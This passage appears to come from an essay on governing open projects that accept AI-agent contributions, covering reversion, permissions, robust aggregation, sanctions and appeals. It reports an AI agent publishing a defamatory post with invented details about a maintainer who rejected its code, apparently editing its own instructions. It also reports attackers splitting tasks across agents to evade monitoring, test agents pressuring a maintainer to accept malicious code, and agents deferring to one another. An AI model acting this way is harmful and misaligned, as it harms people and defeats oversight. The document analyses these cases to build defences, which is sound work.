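Recording what influenced an agent is harder. An agent may open 50 notes and use three, then list only two of them as sources. A log of every note it opened would include the third, but also the 47 it didn't use. The project could keep both the log and the agent's list, and begin a recheck with the notes on the list.

Deleting everything that depends on a false result would waste sound work. Suppose four entries build directly on the result and four more build on each of those, for 20 in total. If *r* is 0.3, fewer than three of the 20 carry the error on average, so deleting them all would discard about 17 sound entries. The project should instead suspend all 20 immediately to stop the error spreading, then recheck the four direct dependents first. If one of those is sound, the entries that rely on the false result only through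 it are also free of the error. With reliable checks, the project would need to examine about nine entries instead of 20.

Agents already working may still have the withdrawn result in their notes, so the software should check each new submission's dependencies against the list of withdrawn entries and return the submission if any match. Hostile operators could also abuse suspension by fabricating a refutation of a popular result to halt many rivals' work. Anyone who asks for a withdrawal should have to supply code and logs, and the suspension should expire unless a second check confirms the fault.

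### Undoing changes quickly

Wikipedia relies heavily on undoing bad edits, because it keeps every earlier version of a page and almost anyone can restore one. ClueBot NG, a program on the English edition, scores each new edit on how much it resembles vandalism and undoes any that score above a threshold, often within seconds.

According to its developers, the program catches about 40% of vandalism when they set the threshold so that it wrongly reverts at most 0.1% of good edits. An earlier setting allowed 0.25% and caught about 55%. Suppose 50,000 of a million edits are vandalism. The effect of the two settings would be:

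| Good edits wrongly reverted | Vandalism caught | Good edits lost | Share of reversions that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 950 | 4.5% |
| 0.25% | 27,500 | 2,375 | 8% |

The looser setting would catch 7,500 more bad edits but also remove 1,425 more good ones. The developers chose the stricter setting, which is reasonable because human editors can catch much of the bad editing it misses, while a newcomer whose first edit is removed may not return.

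Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker measured what happened when ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Bad edits took almost twice as long to be undone, but people and other tools eventually undid them. In a shared memory, if *kr* is normally 0.4, doubling the time to discovery would raise it to 0.8 and increase the average number of bad entries from each error from 1.7 to 5.

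Vandalism is often easy to recognise, since it may consist of insults or blanked pages, but a false claim about a learning rate looks like any other entry. Automatic reversal would work for spam, file deletions and changes that break a test, but catching plausible errors still requires a replication or a reviewer.

Changes are also easier to undo when they are small and recent. If an agent combines a bug fix with 20 other edits and one of those edits is faulty, the maintainers may have to lose the fix to remove the fault. Once other code relies on a change, removing it can break that code. A project can put risky features behind a switch that turns them off, and release a new version to a few users before everyone else. Neither measure can undo a password leak or recall an email, so actions that could expose passwords or send email need approval beforehand.

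### Permissions in stages and second approvals

The English Wikipedia gives new accounts more access as they gain experience. After four days and ten edits, an account can change many pages that newcomers cannot. Editing pages on the most contentious topics usually requires 30 days and 500 edits. These thresholds are easy to apply, but an agent could make 500 trivial corrections in an afternoon. Bots face a more demanding process, in which an operator has to describe what the bot will do and a group of experienced editors usually watches a limited trial before approving it.

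An open project could treat agents as Wikipedia treats bots. A new agent might first comment and run experiments on an isolated machine, then propose changes, and later merge low-risk changes such as documentation edits. The project should grant each permission based on the agent's earlier work of the same kind. An operator can replace an agent's model overnight, so the agent should go back a step after a major change to its model or instructions.

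The xz attack showed that some changes should need two approvals, however experienced the contributor is. These include changes to security code, the release process, the verifier, the permissions themselves and anything that deletes records. A second approval adds much less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so at least one should be a person. Neither reviewer should be the operator who proposed the change or work for that operator.

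Reviewers also need to look at what several changes do together, because someone could split a back door across several patches that might each pass review. A hacking group used a similar method in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It split its work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate agents. According to Anderson, this got past Anthropic's monitoring. A person should therefore examine the combined changes before a release.

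### One false number among many

A project that combines many contributors' numbers into one can use robust averaging, which limits the influence of extreme values. One such method is to take the median, or middle value, instead of the mean. Suppose five operators test the same edit and report that it lowers the loss by 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%. The mean and the median are both 2.0%. If the last operator reports 22.2% instead, the mean triples to 6.0% while the median stays at 2.0%.

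The median does move if many contributors lie. When a share ε of a large number of reports is false and all the false ones are too high, the median lands on the honest value with a fraction

1 / (2(1 − ε))

of the honest reports below it. If the honest reports follow a bell curve, the attack shifts the result by the following amounts:

| False reports | Shift, in standard deviations of the honest reports |
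|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.1 |
| More than 50% | As far as the attackers like |

This protection depends on each report coming from a different operator, so the project should first combine each known operator's reports into one. Correlated errors can also make the median wrong, even without an attack.

The problem is harder when contributors jointly train a model, because each report then contains adjustments to a huge number of settings. Peva Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single dishonest participant can control a plain average of such adjustments, and proposed a robust alternative. In 2019, Gilad Baruch and colleagues defeated several methods of this kind with false adjustments small enough to fall within the normal variation between honest participants. By controlling a fifth of the participants, they halved an image classifier's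 accuracy. A project that accepts adjustments from strangers should therefore also test the resulting model on data that contributors have never seen, and keep earlier versions so that it can restore one if needed.

### Harm outside the project

A project can reject a contribution and still suffer because of it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes what happened after he rejected a change from an agent called MJ Rathbun in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python graphing library with about 130 million downloads a month. The change was meant to make the library faster, but he closed it because the project requires a person who can show that they understand any new code.

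The agent then searched for information about him and published a post on its own blog that accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his position out of insecurity. Some of the details were made up. The agent later apologised, but it left the post online and kept submitting changes to other projects.

Shambaugh examined the records and found that the agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether somebody had told it to attack him, since one message could have been enough.

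The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the post, calling the project a "social experiment". By this account, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, rarely sent it more than ten words at a time, and had not read the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. The instruction file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, but also not to be an "asshole".

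Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it. These are only his estimates, and he was the post's target, but he also lists evidence against the explanation he favors. For example, nobody can verify the operator's account, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

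None of the defences described so far would have prevented this attack, because the harm happened on a website that matplotlib did not control. A project can close routine submissions from a shared account, so that an angry operator or agent has no individual to blame. It can also appoint someone to report attacks to the host and publish a correction. Shambaugh had to do much of that himself, and spent hours on a public reply the same day.

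### Who answers for an agent?

Three parties could have stopped MJ Rathbun or made it less likely to do harm:

| Party | What it controls | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The agent's instructions, accounts and power switch | Can stay anonymous |
| The developer | How the model or agent software behaves by default | May not see what the agent is doing, or be able to stop it |
| The host | The accounts and pages that the agent uses | Sees what the agent publishes, but usually not its instructions |

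The operator should be the first to answer for damage an agent causes, because the operator chose to let it act unsupervised and could switch it off. A comment from MJ Rathbun's account claimed that an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions. But the account became inactive on GitHub around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

Responsibility is less clear when an agent's instructions change. The agent's software let it edit its own instruction file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared. An operator who allows this is still responsible for what follows, just as someone who installs updates without reading them is. A project could reasonably ask operators to keep every version of the file and hand over the history after an incident.

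None of this works if nobody can find the operator. Shambaugh compares the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which published an article about the incident with quotations an AI tool had invented. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the site and the reporter had a reputation to protect. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable for them and require platforms to help trace who runs them. A known operator can also help with repairs. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which the institute's agents pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute then notified the people affected and helped GitHub clean up.

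Developers should answer for faults that recur among operators who give ordinary instructions. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training its agents to work under another agent's direction helped cause them to defer to one another in the Hugging Face incident. An outside operator could not have removed that tendency. But a developer can do little about a particular agent if its model runs on the operator's own computer, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company saw everything the agent did.

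When the operator is missing, the host can usually still act. It can suspend an account within minutes and may hold information about who opened it. It can't judge every technical dispute, so its duties should centre on plain abuse, such as harassment, impersonation and malicious code. It should also preserve evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so there would be a public record.

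### Sanctions that grow with the offence

A project needs someone with the authority to remove work and punish whoever sent it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation water for generations. She found that those that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions, mild for a first or minor offence and heavier for a serious or repeated one. Community members, or people answerable to them, imposed these sanctions.

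Mild first penalties make sense because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose reviewers mistake 1% of an honest operator's contributions for offences. After 100 contributions, a rule that bans operators for one offence would have expelled 63% of such operators, while a rule that requires three would have expelled about 8%. The three-offence rule would still ban an operator whose contributions are offences half the time after six submissions on average.

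For an ordinary offence, a project might begin by removing the work and explaining why. If the same operator offends again, the project could lower the operator's submission limit, then suspend all of the operator's agents, and finally ban the operator. The project should skip the early steps for anyone who submits a back door. An agent's apology shouldn't count for much unless the operator also shows what has changed in the agent's instructions or supervision.

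A project needs different procedures for stopping harm and for punishing someone. Any maintainer should be able to suspend an account for a few days, because waiting for a committee could let an attack continue. A permanent ban can wait for a decision by two people who weren't involved in the dispute. Even after a ban, the project can keep the operator's earlier work if a verifier has confirmed it.

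In the communities Ostrom studied, a farmer who took too much water could not come back the next day under another name, but an operator in an open project often can. Graduated sanctions therefore work best on operators who have something to lose, such as a deposit or a good record.

### Appeals and what they cost

Ostrom also found that lasting communities had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. In Valencia, judges elected by the farmers meet every Thursday outside the cathedral, hear complaints about irrigation water in person, and usually rule on the spot. Wikipedia has several levels of appeal. A user blocked by an administrator can ask for a review, normally by a different administrator, and an elected committee handles the hardest disputes.

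An open project needs appeals because its filters produce false alarms, its maintainers can be wrong, and rivals may accuse one another falsely. But an agent can write an appeal as easily as a pull request. Suppose a project removes 1,000 contributions a month, 50 of them by mistake, and each appeal takes half an hour to review. If contributors appeal every removal, reviewers spend 500 hours restoring 50 contributions, or ten hours for each. If the project instead accepts only appeals that identify a specific error or offer new evidence, it might receive 100, including 40 of the 50 justified ones. Reviewers would then spend 50 hours, or an hour and a quarter per restored contribution, but the other ten mistakes would never be corrected.

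The platform in *Research-Native by Construction* applies a similar rule to its own agents. After an agent reports that it cannot proceed, the platform does not restart it on the same task until its inputs or the material it depends on have changed. The refusal must list the ways forward, including asking a person. The developers added this requirement after finding that models learn to work around a refusal that offers no way forward. Under an earlier design, automatic checks could end a run, and agents later corrected only 11 of 87 failures.

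A project could tell a rejected contributor what evidence would change the decision, and limit each operator to a few appeals a month. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide each appeal. The project should also review a random sample of removals that nobody appealed, because a newcomer with a good case may leave instead of appealing. When an appeal succeeds, the project should correct the operator's record and restore the contribution, along with any suspended work that relied on it. To make this possible, it should not delete anything until the time for appeals has passed.
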